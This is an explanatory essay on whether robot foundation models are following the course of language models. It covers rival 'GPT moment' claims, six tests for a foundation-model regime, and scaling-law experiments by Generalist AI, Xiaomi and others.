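# Whether robotics is following the path of language models, and what evidence would settle it

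## The claim and the two kinds of model it compares

A foundation model is an AI model that its developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. A robot foundation model applies the same idea to controlling a robot's movements. Its developers want one model to fold laundry, pack boxes and wipe tables, jobs that engineers used to program separately. Since 2023, researchers, companies and investors have claimed that robotics is repeating the course that language models took. They usually compare its progress to the models that OpenAI released between 2018 and 2022, saying that robotics has had its "GPT-1 moment" or its "GPT-3 moment", or will soon have its "ChatGPT moment".

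### Rival dates

People who compare robotics to language models disagree about which stage robotics has reached. In 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI placed robotics' "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model that turned a camera image and a typed request directly into commands for a robot arm. The team at Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, describes its work as "the GPT-1 moment for robotics", a much earlier stage, according to the notes to Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here*, an April 2026 podcast interview with the company's co-founder Quan Vuong. In August 2026 another start-up, Generalist AI, released a model named GEN-1.5. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist AI, reported that unnamed researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other labs had hailed the model as the "GPT-3 moment for robotics".

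These comparisons cannot all be right if they use the same scale. If RT-2 was robotics' GPT-3, the field passed its GPT-1 moment before July 2023 and could not still be in it in 2026, and the moment claimed for GEN-1.5 had already happened three years before that model arrived. Five members of Google's RT-2 team left to help found Physical Intelligence, according to Understanding AI, and that company places its own newer models two stages behind the one claimed for RT-2.

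Others have placed robotics at different stages of language models' development. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a Google roboticist, did so before RT-2 came out, as The Cognitive Revolution's host recalled a year later in *Robotics Research Update, with Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind*. *Foundation Models in AI Robotics* (2025), by the robotics company PrismaX, gives a different stage, as does SEP's *Robot Foundation Models Are Not What I Was Expecting*, written by a developer. Generalist AI had already made its own comparison in April 2026 for GEN-1, the model before GEN-1.5.

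| Point in robotics | Stage assigned | What the comparison rests on | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Between GPT-2 and GPT-3 | State of the field, with too little data as the barrier | Gopalakrishnan, in The Cognitive Revolution |
| July 2023, RT-2 | GPT-3 | Size and generality | Understanding AI |
| 2025, Nvidia's GR00T | GPT-2 | One approach working across tasks and hardware | PrismaX |
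| 2025, the whole field | GPT-1 (2018) | Models still need extra training before use | SEP |
| April 2026, Physical Intelligence's models | GPT-1 | One model for any robot and any task | The company's team, in Y Combinator |
| April 2026, GEN-1 | GPT-3 | Commercial usefulness | Generalist AI |
| August 2026, GEN-1.5 | GPT-3 | Learning a task from very few examples | Radical Ventures |

In the second column, robotics goes from GPT-3 back to GPT-1 between 2023 and early 2026 and then forward again, even though the robots kept improving. This is mostly because the comparisons rest on different criteria, as the third column shows. Understanding AI compares size. RT-2's predecessor had 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), and RT-2 had billions. Radical compares how models learn new tasks. OpenAI titled its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot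 Learners*, and Generalist AI deliberately echoed it with *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Yet in April Generalist had compared GEN-1 to GPT-3 because both could do work that somebody would pay for. Generalist has therefore compared two of its models to GPT-3 within four months, for different reasons.

### What changed between GPT-1 and ChatGPT

Given a stretch of text, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answers are already in the text.

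OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) showed that a model pretrained this way could do well on a range of language tasks if engineers briefly trained it again for each one. GPT-2 (2019) was bigger, wrote coherent paragraphs, and could attempt some tasks without that extra training, though often poorly. Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, remembers it in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine* as "sort of like a parlor trick", good for a story about unicorns in Peru. He says it mattered because its builders could see the output growing more coherent as they added data and made the model larger.

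GPT-3 (2020) followed from that observation. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A single model could now translate, answer trivia questions and do much else without separate training for each task. It could also learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user typed a question about who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, then the answer, then the same question about *War and Peace*, the model would reply with an author's name in the same format. Researchers call performance zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot depending on whether the model gets no examples, one or several. According to Generalist AI, GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy across a broad set of tasks with one example and up to about 65% with around a hundred. OpenAI also began selling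 access to GPT-3, and businesses used it for tasks such as writing advertising copy.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, owed its success more to post-training than to size. Post-training adapts a pretrained model to particular uses. OpenAI turned a text predictor into something anyone could talk to by training it on answers written by people and on people's ratings of its answers. From 2024, developers trained reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering. They also gave models tools and better ways of handling long tasks. The resulting agents, such as the coding program Claude Code (2025), carry out jobs over many steps.

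GPT-3 combined a jump in size, a jump in generality, learning from examples and the first commercial uses. If the developers' claims hold, different robotics models brought these changes in different years. RT-2 brought the jump in size in 2023, GEN-1's developer claimed it was commercially useful in April 2026, and GEN-1.5 learned from a single demonstration that August. Each speaker may therefore be describing one feature accurately, even though the dates are three years apart.

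The phrase "ChatGPT moment" has the same problem. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that moment was "nearly here" for physical AI. O'Connor, in *When robots meet commercial reality*, challenged him on adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and she expected a much longer wait if he meant anything similar. *The $14 Billion Robot Company That Doesn't Make a Single Robot*, a contributor's article published by The Next Web in August 2026, argues the opposite. It presents Skild AI, a Pittsburgh start-up whose models run factory robots, as proof that Huang was right, because those robots earn revenue. Earning revenue from factories is a much easier standard to meet than reaching 100 million users. The roboticist Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, uses a third standard, that a person with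 no training in robotics can teach the robot to solve a problem of their own.

### How a robot foundation model folds a shirt

A robot with two arms stands at a table with a crumpled shirt on it. The model that controls the robot receives the latest camera images, the current positions of its joints (how far each elbow is bent, how wide each gripper is open) and a written instruction, "fold the shirt". From these it computes where the arms should move next. A single network does all of this, instead of one program finding the collar and another planning the reach. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that such systems adapt and learn better than a chain of separate modules.

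Google's RT-2 took a camera image and a question about what the robot should do, and it output tokens, as any language model would, except that these tokens were numbers. There were eight, and seven of them set the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the model received it with the same question. A simple task might need dozens of rounds.

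Robots need about 50 new commands a second to move smoothly, but the smallest version of RT-2 produced only around five, so the arm jerked. Physical Intelligence's models instead produce a chunk of up to 50 consecutive movements, enough for one second of folding at 50 commands a second. They use flow matching, a technique related to the methods behind image generators, which computes all the movements in parallel, whereas a language model produces one token after another. The robot carries out part of the chunk, the cameras deliver new images, and the model computes another chunk based on how the shirt now lies. GEN-1.5 takes in up to 30 seconds of video along with language and joint readings, and it produces movement at 100 steps a second.

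The second look matters because cloth rarely lands the same way twice. Levine describes a test in late 2024 in which a robot was supposed to take shirts from a hamper one at a time but picked up two. He assumed the attempt had failed. The robot put both on the table, pulled them apart, put one back and folded the other. He thinks this behavior came from something in its training data.

That data comes in two phases, as it does for language. Pretraining gives the model its broad background, and developers disagree about what that should be. Google began with a vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web, which already linked the word "shirt" to pictures of shirts but had not been trained to move an arm. Google DeepMind (2023) then trained it further on recordings from 13 robots in an office kitchen and called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Most of the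 industry adopted this approach. Generalist AI instead trained GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours of physical activity, all recorded from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data.

Post-training then trains the model to fold shirts. The data usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely and folds one shirt after another while a computer records the images and movements. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predicted movements are close to the person's. Generalist says GEN-1's best results required about one hour of robot data per task. Some developers also have the model practice and learn from its own attempts. Generalist credits this practice with making GEN-1 faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

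Post-training also has to adapt the model to the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular arms, grippers, cameras and controls. The joint movements that fold a sleeve on one robot may knock the shirt off the table on another with longer arms. GEN-1's hour of robot data has to cover both the robot and the task, because neither appears in its earlier training. Physical Intelligence trains its model on many kinds of robot from the start, hoping its skills will transfer between them.

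The two kinds of model still differ greatly in how their training data is obtained. A language model has to produce sentences, and the web is full of them. The web is also full of pictures of shirts, but a picture doesn't show how the joints moved or how hard the fingers gripped, so somebody has to record that. OpenAI could collect most of GPT-3's text ready-made, whereas Google had to build three test kitchens and took 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots. The ratio between that figure and GPT-3's 300 billion tokens doesn't mean much, because demonstrations and tokens are different units.

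### Three claims in one slogan

To say that robotics is following language models is to make up to three claims, and each can hold without the others.

The method claim is that the approach used for language models also works for robots: train a large model on broad data, adapt it, and expect it to improve as the model and the data grow. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7*, a newsletter guide to VLAs, describes companies that use VLAs as betting on this. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a reason for doubt in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026). Picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the dynamics of the hand and the contact with the cup, which he considers far more complex than predicting the next word. But a harder problem might simply need more data. The supply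 of data is the more serious worry, and Gopalakrishnan raised it in 2023. Levine adds that a large quantity of data is not enough. A welding arm in a car factory may make a million welds a month, but a model trained on them will be good at welding cars, not at robot tasks in general.

Levine is also wary of assuming that anyone has found the right method yet. Before the transformer, researchers built language models on the LSTM, which gained much less from scale. Robotics may still be at the LSTM stage. "The same method" currently covers several methods. Google's successors build on web-trained models, Generalist starts from physical data, and a third group wants models that learn to predict how a scene will change.

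The stages claim is that robot models gain the same abilities as language models in the same order. Language models first produced coherent but useless text, then learned from examples and gained their first paying customers in the same stage, then reached mass use, and then became agents. The order in robotics already looks different, because Generalist announced commercial viability for GEN-1 four months before it announced one-shot learning for GEN-1.5. Paxton also points out that in-context learning emerged in language models without anyone training for it, while developers of robot models often have to build it in deliberately. Generalist says GEN-1.5 is an exception. If Paxton is right about other robot models, a robot that learns from one demonstration may have the ability that made GPT-3 famous without having reached GPT-3's stage.

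The speed claim is that the intervals will match as well. SEP's developer argues that robot models in 2025 stood where language models stood in 2018. ChatGPT came about four and a half years after GPT-1, so he expects about five more years before ordinary software developers can work with robots nearly as easily as they now work with language models. Such forecasts depend on the starting point chosen, and the three that follow differ in that alone, not in anything about the robots. ChatGPT followed GPT-3 by about two and a half years, so on Understanding AI's dating, robotics' equivalent of ChatGPT was due in early 2026. On Radical's dating it is due in early 2029, and on Physical Intelligence's in late 2030.

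Levine accepts some of the claims but not others. He expects scale to do for robots what it did for text, and he thinks the missing pieces are close. But he does not use the progress of language models to predict a timetable, because he says robotics is "not yet at that predictable scaling stage", and he warns against expecting each month's model to improve along a known curve.

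## Six tests for calling robotics a foundation-model field

Levine's remark that robotics has not reached predictable scaling does not specify what reaching it would involve. The usual starting point is the definition of "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford paper that introduced the term. The definition requires only that developers train a model on broad data and can adapt it to "a wide range of downstream tasks".

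The Stanford researchers singled out two marks of foundation models, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that training produces a behavior that nobody built in. Their main example is GPT-3's in-context learning, which OpenAI neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, replied that this describes self-organizing systems in general. He reserves the word for a change in kind that follows from a change in quantity, as when ice melts because the temperature rises. Any robot that learned to fold from recordings, with no hand-written folding program, shows emergence in the Stanford sense, but in Steinhardt's sense it would need an ability that smaller models lacked and that appeared when its developers trained a larger one.

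Homogenization means that many applications depend on the same few methods, and eventually on the same few models. By this test, language became a foundation-model field after Google released BERT in 2018 and before GPT-3 existed. Before 2019, pretraining language models was one specialty among several. By 2021, according to Bommasani and colleagues, almost all the leading language systems were adapted from BERT or a handful of similar models, so any flaw in those models could spread to everything built on them.

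Neither the definition nor its two marks set a level of performance. A model trained on recordings from fifty kinds of robot and adaptable to two hundred tasks would meet the definition even if the adapted robots failed seven attempts out of ten. Bommasani and Percy Liang accept this in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), where they call a foundation "fundamentally unfinished" and add that nobody should assume it is good. Homogenization doesn't show that a model performs well either, since a whole field can settle on one approach for lack of a better one. People who compare robotics to language models are making the stronger claim that robotics has entered a foundation-model regime, in which progress comes mainly and predictably from broad pretraining rather than from building for each task.

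### The tests and their origins

Six tests can distinguish that claim from the bare definition. No source proposes them as a set. Both the list and the conditions for passing in robotics are syntheses of criteria that researchers, developers and investors have published separately.

The scaling test comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that a language model's error falls along a predictable curve as its size, data and computing power grow. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) applied the same test to robots in a meta-analysis of 327 papers. Two more tests come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which checked whether lower error brought better results on actual tasks and compared the general model with specialists, meaning models trained or tuned for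 one task.

There are several versions of the new-task test. Radical Ventures requires competence after a few examples, whether the model learns from them in context or through efficient further training. Paxton suggests that the ideal way to specify a task is a single demonstration on the same hardware. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* and the trade publication The Robot Report use a stricter condition, that the model should need no training for the particular task.

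The transfer test comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who hoped that robot models would adapt to new environments and embodiments from a few examples. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds of transfer among the advantages of such models but doesn't specify how much transfer is enough. The product test comes from the robot developer Physical Intelligence. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026) describes how someone with an idea for a language app can call an existing model, but concedes, "Robotics is not like this, yet."

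| Test | What to measure | What language models showed | What would pass in robotics | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Error on data held back from training, as model size, data and computing power grow | 2020: a smooth curve over several orders of magnitude, which GPT-3 extended by two more | A curve fitted to small models predicts a larger model's error before anyone trains it | Error levels off while model and data are still growing together |
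| Task success | Whether models with lower error complete more tasks | 2020: gains on most tasks, sudden jumps on some, none on a few | Lower action prediction error goes with a higher success rate on real robots, across many tasks | Error keeps falling but the robots succeed no more often |
| Specialist | One model's results against those of models tuned for each task | 2020: GPT-3 beat tuned models on a few tasks and trailed them on many | One set of weights matches strong specialists on the same robots, over a wide range of tasks | Only separately tuned models are reliable enough to use |
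| New task | Demonstrations, hours and gradient steps needed for a task absent from training | 2020: typically 10 to 100 examples in the input, with no gradient steps | An instruction or a handful of demonstrations brings success close to that on trained tasks | Every new task needs many more hours of teleoperation |
| Transfer | Success rate in new places and on new embodiments, against familiar ones | 2020: a roughly constant penalty on unfamiliar kinds of text; no equivalent of a new body | A small drop in new buildings without new recordings; a new robot needs little data | Each site or robot needs its own large dataset |
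| Product | Products that outside companies run on the model, and the engineering each one took | 2020–2021: non-experts prototyped applications on GPT-3; GitHub built Copilot on OpenAI's Codex | Companies independent of the developer run products after light adaptation | Customers must write controllers, build data pipelines or train their own models |

### From error to success

Kaplan and his colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Doubling a model's size cut its error by only about 5%, but it did so reliably, which was what mattered to anyone deciding whether to pay for a much larger model. This pattern held only when nothing else was in short supply. Returns diminished if the model grew while the data stayed fixed, or if the data grew while the model stayed fixed. If error levels off in a robotics experiment, the model may therefore have outgrown its data.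 The result counts against scaling only if both the model and the data were growing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ between experimental settings. A curve that fits results from robots picking up blocks may therefore not hold for laundry. This is one reason the table requires a prediction made in advance. Another is that almost any set of past results will lie near some curve if there is enough freedom in choosing the formula.

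Lower prediction error is useful only if the model also performs tasks better. Brown and colleagues considered whether GPT-3's lower error came from learning quirks of its training text, but rejected this explanation because results improved across a broad range of language tasks. The improvement was uneven, though. Arithmetic jumped between the 13-billion-parameter version and the full model, which could reliably add and subtract two-digit numbers. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version scored at almost exactly chance, and only the largest showed signs of progress. On another task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest stayed at chance however the researchers phrased the question. Nobody could have predicted from the smooth error curve when a particular skill would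 appear, or whether it would.

Action prediction error and task success can also diverge because a robot's movements change what its cameras see next, a feedback loop that Bommasani and colleagues identify as a difference from language and vision research. Action prediction error is the gap between the movement a model predicts and the one in a recording held back from training. In a teleoperated recording, a person controlled the robot, so every camera image shows a situation that the person got into. When the model controls the robot, a slight error in the first fold of a shirt can leave a sleeve where it never lay in any recording. Two models with almost the same prediction error may therefore differ a good deal in how many shirts they finish, so only trials on robots can settle the task-success test.

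### Fair opponents and new tasks

The result of the specialist test depends heavily on which specialist the general model is compared with. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 when given 32 examples per task. That was slightly above the 69.0 of a version of BERT trained on the benchmark's own data and far below the 89.0 of the best tuned system, so the same experiment could be reported as a success or a failure. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an outside survey of the field, noted that GPT-3 beat leading specialists on some tasks but not on others, including SuperGLUE. A fair test for robots would compare the general model with the best specialist anyone can build for the same arm, using at least as much data on the task. A company that builds both models has little reason to spend months improving the specialist.

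The word "general" is also ambiguous, because a model can be specialized in robotics but general across robot tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, after its release in September 2026. Among the models it overtook was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which the article calls specialized. π0.5 is specialized in controlling robots, but its developers built it as a general-purpose robot model. The ranking therefore compares two general models and doesn't show whether either could beat a model tuned for a single task, such as folding towels.

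The new-task test depends on what counts as "little" data, and SuperGLUE results give a point of comparison. The fine-tuned BERT model learned from about 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 scored slightly higher with 256 in total, nearly 500 times fewer. If a specialist robot model needs 100 hours of demonstrations, an equal reduction would leave about 12 minutes. This is only a rough guide, because BERT was a weak baseline by then, but halving the data for a new task would be a much smaller reduction than GPT-3's.

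Establishing that a task is new is harder. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples or recognized patterns it had met in training. They had also tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining was too expensive. They later found that the remaining questions had little effect on most benchmark results. Robot developers face the same problem. If the training recordings show thousands of shirts being folded, folding a towel is not really a new task.

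Word choice can hide a weak result on the new-task test. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), a commentary on a Google DeepMind robot model, remarks that researchers focus on transfer learning when their zero-shot results "aren't super strong yet". It adds that the line between transfer and generalization is blurry once a model adapts in context. A claim to have passed the test should therefore include the number of demonstrations and gradient steps the model used, whatever the process is called.

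### New places, new bodies and outside customers

When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text unlike the training data, error was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it kept falling on both kinds of text as the models grew. GPT-3's translations show how much a skill can depend on the training data. About 93% of its training text was in English. On BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, it reached 39.5 from Romanian into English, almost level with the best system trained for translation. From English into Romanian it scored 21.0, against 38.5 for the best such system. A robot trained mostly in American kitchens might similarly do well in some unfamiliar places and badly in others, so a tester would want to know which ones its developers chose for their tests.

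Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a new kitchen. A model that had learned that stoves usually stand against walls would still have to adapt to that kitchen's layout and equipment. A language model never has to control different bodies, so GPT-3 is no guide to how far a skill should transfer from one robot arm to another.

Wang Xingxing, who heads the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has proposed a threshold for how well a robot should perform in new places. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, he would accept a robot that completes 80% of its tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments, working only from spoken or typed commands. Combining new places with instruction-only use makes the threshold demanding, but it is looser than it sounds. A robot that completed 80% of its tasks in four homes out of five and none in the fifth would meet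 it while completing 64% of what people asked of it. The threshold also means little until somebody specifies the tasks, since putting a cup in a sink would count as much as cooking dinner.

The product test looks for products built outside the organization that made the model. Google search used BERT as one of its signals, but this is a weak example because Google made BERT. Better examples are GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex, and the applications that people without machine-learning expertise prototyped on GPT-3. Outsiders needed access first, and the essay *scaling hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 drew some public notice only once OpenAI had let a limited number of people try it. In robotics, Physical Intelligence says that a company without an existing model to build on must develop its own controllers, data pipelines and models before starting on its actual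 product. A customer who supplies an afternoon of recordings hasn't rebuilt the model, but one who needs the developer's engineers on site for half a year has come close. Observers may struggle to tell how much work a deployment took, because companies rarely publish this.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same tests

Neither model passed all six when it was released. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and Kaplan's curves, which covered models of its size, were not published until January 2020. GPT-2 answered only 4% of questions correctly on the Natural Questions benchmark, and by the time of GPT-3 it was more than 35 points behind the best system on a set of conversational questions. It mostly could not learn from a few examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. It did show some transfer, translating a little between French and English although the filter on its training text had missed only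 10 megabytes of French. It was of little use as a basis for products.

GPT-3 did much better. It passed the scaling and new-task tests, and it passed the task-success test on most tasks. It had a mixed record against specialists, and it transferred well to some kinds of text and poorly to others. It met the product test only after its release, as OpenAI opened access. So a robot model that fails one test, or passes two only in part, could still be at a stage like GPT-3's, and requiring a clean pass on all six would hold robotics to a stricter standard than GPT-3 met.

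Several robot models could also together provide evidence for all six tests without any one resembling GPT-3. A claim about a particular model's "GPT-3 moment" therefore needs most of the evidence to come from that model.

### How a narrow system could pass

Most of the tests are weak on their own. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) cites work from 2017 to support the view that deep-learning models often improve predictably with size, data and computing power. A model doesn't need breadth to follow that pattern. One that only folds T-shirts could show a perfect scaling curve and fold more of them as its error fell. A robot vacuum cleaner works in homes that are new to it, so it meets half of the transfer test. Software that reads license plates can be built into dozens of other companies' parking systems, so it easily passes the product test.

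The other two tests can also mislead, though less obviously. A model trained on four kinds of block-stacking may beat four poor specialist models, and a robot that has picked up thousands of red cups needs no demonstration to pick up a blue one. Both problems are avoided if the tasks differ widely in objects, movements and length, and if someone other than the developer chooses them. A robot that can only fold T-shirts would then fail if the list included unloading a dishwasher. All six tests need this breadth of tasks to distinguish a foundation-model regime from competent engineering. It is also the most expensive condition to meet, because every extra task requires more trials on a physical robot.

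### Method, stages and speed

Four tests bear on the method claim. The scaling and task-success tests concern whether larger models and more data keep producing better robots. The specialist test checks whether a model tuned for each task always performs better for the same effort. If it does, broad pretraining may be improving steadily without being the best way to build a robot. The transfer test is relevant because the purpose of training a model broadly is to reuse what it learned elsewhere.

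The new-task and product tests bear mainly on the stages claim. Language models passed both at dates known with some confidence, so robotics results can be compared with theirs. If robotics models passed the tests in a different order, that would weaken the stages claim but not the method claim. The same would be true if a model passed the new-task test after its developers had deliberately designed it to learn in context, because other abilities might then not emerge without being designed in too.

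Showing how fast robotics is improving requires at least two dated results on the same measure, such as the hours of demonstrations needed for an unfamiliar task in one year and in the next, so passing any of the tests once is not enough. Even an excellent scaling curve only relates error to hours of recordings. To predict dates from it, a forecaster would also have to know how fast companies can record those hours.

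## Scaling experiments

In November 2025 Generalist AI published a formula for how far a robot model's error falls as its developers add pretraining data. It has the same form as the curves that OpenAI's researchers fitted to language models in 2020:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the action prediction error on a given task after post-training. D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories (recorded sequences of movement), though it could also be measured in hours. The constant D_c is the amount of data at which the error would equal 1, and it sets how high the curve sits for that task. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as data increases. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the formula is a straight line, and a larger α makes it steeper.

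Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, whatever the value of D_c. That is 1,024 times as much if α is 0.1, and about ten times as much if α is 0.3. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings when it published the formula and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate it would need nearly five years to collect ten times as much data, and more than 500 years to collect 1,024 times as much. A company could therefore plan to improve its robots by recording more data if its exponent were 0.3, but at 0.1 it would need a much cheaper source of data or a better method.

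The formula also lets the error keep falling toward zero, which is unrealistic. Two people may fold the same shirt differently, and no model can always predict which way a particular person chose. Researchers therefore often add a floor, a level of error that more data cannot remove. *Mind to Hand* (2025), a paper on a robot model that reasons before acting, uses such a formula and reports that its predicted errors closely matched the observed ones. If the floor is 60% of today's error, no amount of data will halve that error. Curves with and without a floor can look almost the same over a short range of data sizes but give very different forecasts for larger datasets.

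### The language-model baseline

Kaplan and colleagues found exponents below 0.1 for language models. Each doubling of model size cut error by 5%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.07, so halving the error would take a model roughly ten thousand times larger. Language models improved greatly even though error fell slowly, partly because small reductions in error brought new abilities and partly because companies could use thousands of times more text and computing power. Robot developers have to record most of their data, so an exponent that was good enough for language could make progress too expensive for them.

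Kaplan and colleagues used their curves to recommend spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the model and its data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same computing power. By this standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size. Kaplan's curves were smooth and the recommendation was still wrong, which is a reason for caution about robotics curves that come from a single training recipe.

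### GEN-0

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced the formula and the GEN-0 model, which was later the baseline for GEN-1. The 270,000 hours of data show people and robots handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

Generalist first compared models of different sizes on a long task that it had withheld from training. The model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving during training, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls the small model's behavior ossification, a term from language-model research for weights that no longer absorb new data, and describes the difference between the models as a "phase transition". But it tested only three sizes, with none between 1 billion and 6 billion, so the change could be sudden or gradual within that range.

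Generalist then pretrained models on different-sized subsets of the data and post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Models pretrained on more data had lower prediction error on all 16 sets. Generalist fitted its power law to results like these. For one task set, which involved sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace, it extended the curve to predict the error after pretraining on a billion trajectories. The announcement does not include results from a later model to test that forecast.

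Generalist also ran blind A/B trials on robots, in which evaluators did not know which model was in control. Models with more pretraining completed more tasks after post-training on 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came from models that had the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data, about a hundred times as much. Different people collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the gains did not come from overlap between the two. The trials are good evidence that pretraining helps, but the 99% figure is little guide to how a robot performs with only a few hours of task data.

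The announcement's text and captions give no value for α or D_c, so a reader cannot tell from them whether halving GEN-0's error would take ten times the data or a thousand times. The text also omits the number of robot trials, which matters because small tests are noisy. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the same trained models twice on a low-cost arm, and the scores differed by an average of two successes in ten. An improvement from 60% to 80% could easily be noise after ten attempts, but that would be unlikely after several hundred.

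Another weakness of the formula is that D counts every trajectory equally. Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. If the next 270,000 hours are more repetitive than the first, the error may stop following the curve even though the fit was sound. The curve also implies that more data would still help, although Generalist headed part of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

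### Two experiments at 20,000 hours

In July 2026, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. The scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of those hours because computing power was limited. Xiaomi trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of this smaller set and measured the error in its movements on data held back from training.

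More data gave lower error. With the two smallest fractions of the data, the error fell and then began to rise as training continued, a sign that the model was memorizing its recordings instead of learning from them. Xiaomi stopped those runs early. With 50% and 100% of the data, the error fell throughout training.

Xiaomi then post-trained the models on robot data and tested them in new rooms with new objects. The four tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. All four appeared in the post-training data, so this tested transfer to new settings, not the learning of new tasks. A model without pretraining on movements succeeded in 26% of attempts. Pretraining on an eighth of the data raised this to 53%, and the full 20,000 hours raised it to 75%.

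These success rates allow a rough estimate of an exponent. As the data grew eightfold, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3. The last doubling raised Xiaomi's success rate by six percentage points, which gives almost the same value. If the trend continued, a model pretrained on all 100,000 hours would succeed in about 85% of attempts at these tasks. Halving the failure rate again, to 12.5%, would take about 200,000 hours. A few averages over four tasks are weak evidence for any law, but the forecast can be tested.

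Success also rose with model size, from 61% with 2 billion parameters to 75% with 5 billion and 79% with 10 billion. Prediction error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck. This is compatible with GEN-0's result, because a 2-billion-parameter model may be large enough for 20,000 hours of data even though a 1-billion-parameter model is too small for a much larger dataset.

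Six months earlier, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, had reported a similar trend for LingBot-VLA, a model from the company Robbyant, but they measured success instead of prediction error. They increased their data, collected by teleoperating nine kinds of two-armed robot, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. On 25 of the 100 tasks in *The Great March 100* (2026), a benchmark for physical robots, both the success rate and the share of steps completed continued to rise. The trend was similar on each of three robots, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that more data had stopped helping.

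The low absolute success rates make that finding less impressive. Across the whole benchmark, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed about 17% of its attempts, against 13% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. On one robot, it failed all 15 attempts at more than a third of the tasks. With so much room to improve, it would be surprising if its success rate had already leveled off. The result shows that 20,000 hours was not enough, but doesn't indicate how many hours would be.

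### Averages over unlike tasks

Few companies publish exponents, but other researchers can estimate them from published results. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, collected 198 papers, about a fifth of which compared different amounts of data, model sizes or computing power. For each comparison they fitted a power law with a floor, using the robot's failure rate as the error. After they removed poor fits, the median exponent for data was about 0.27 and the one for model size about 0.38. The exponent for computing power was 0.15, but all the curves used to estimate it came from a single paper.

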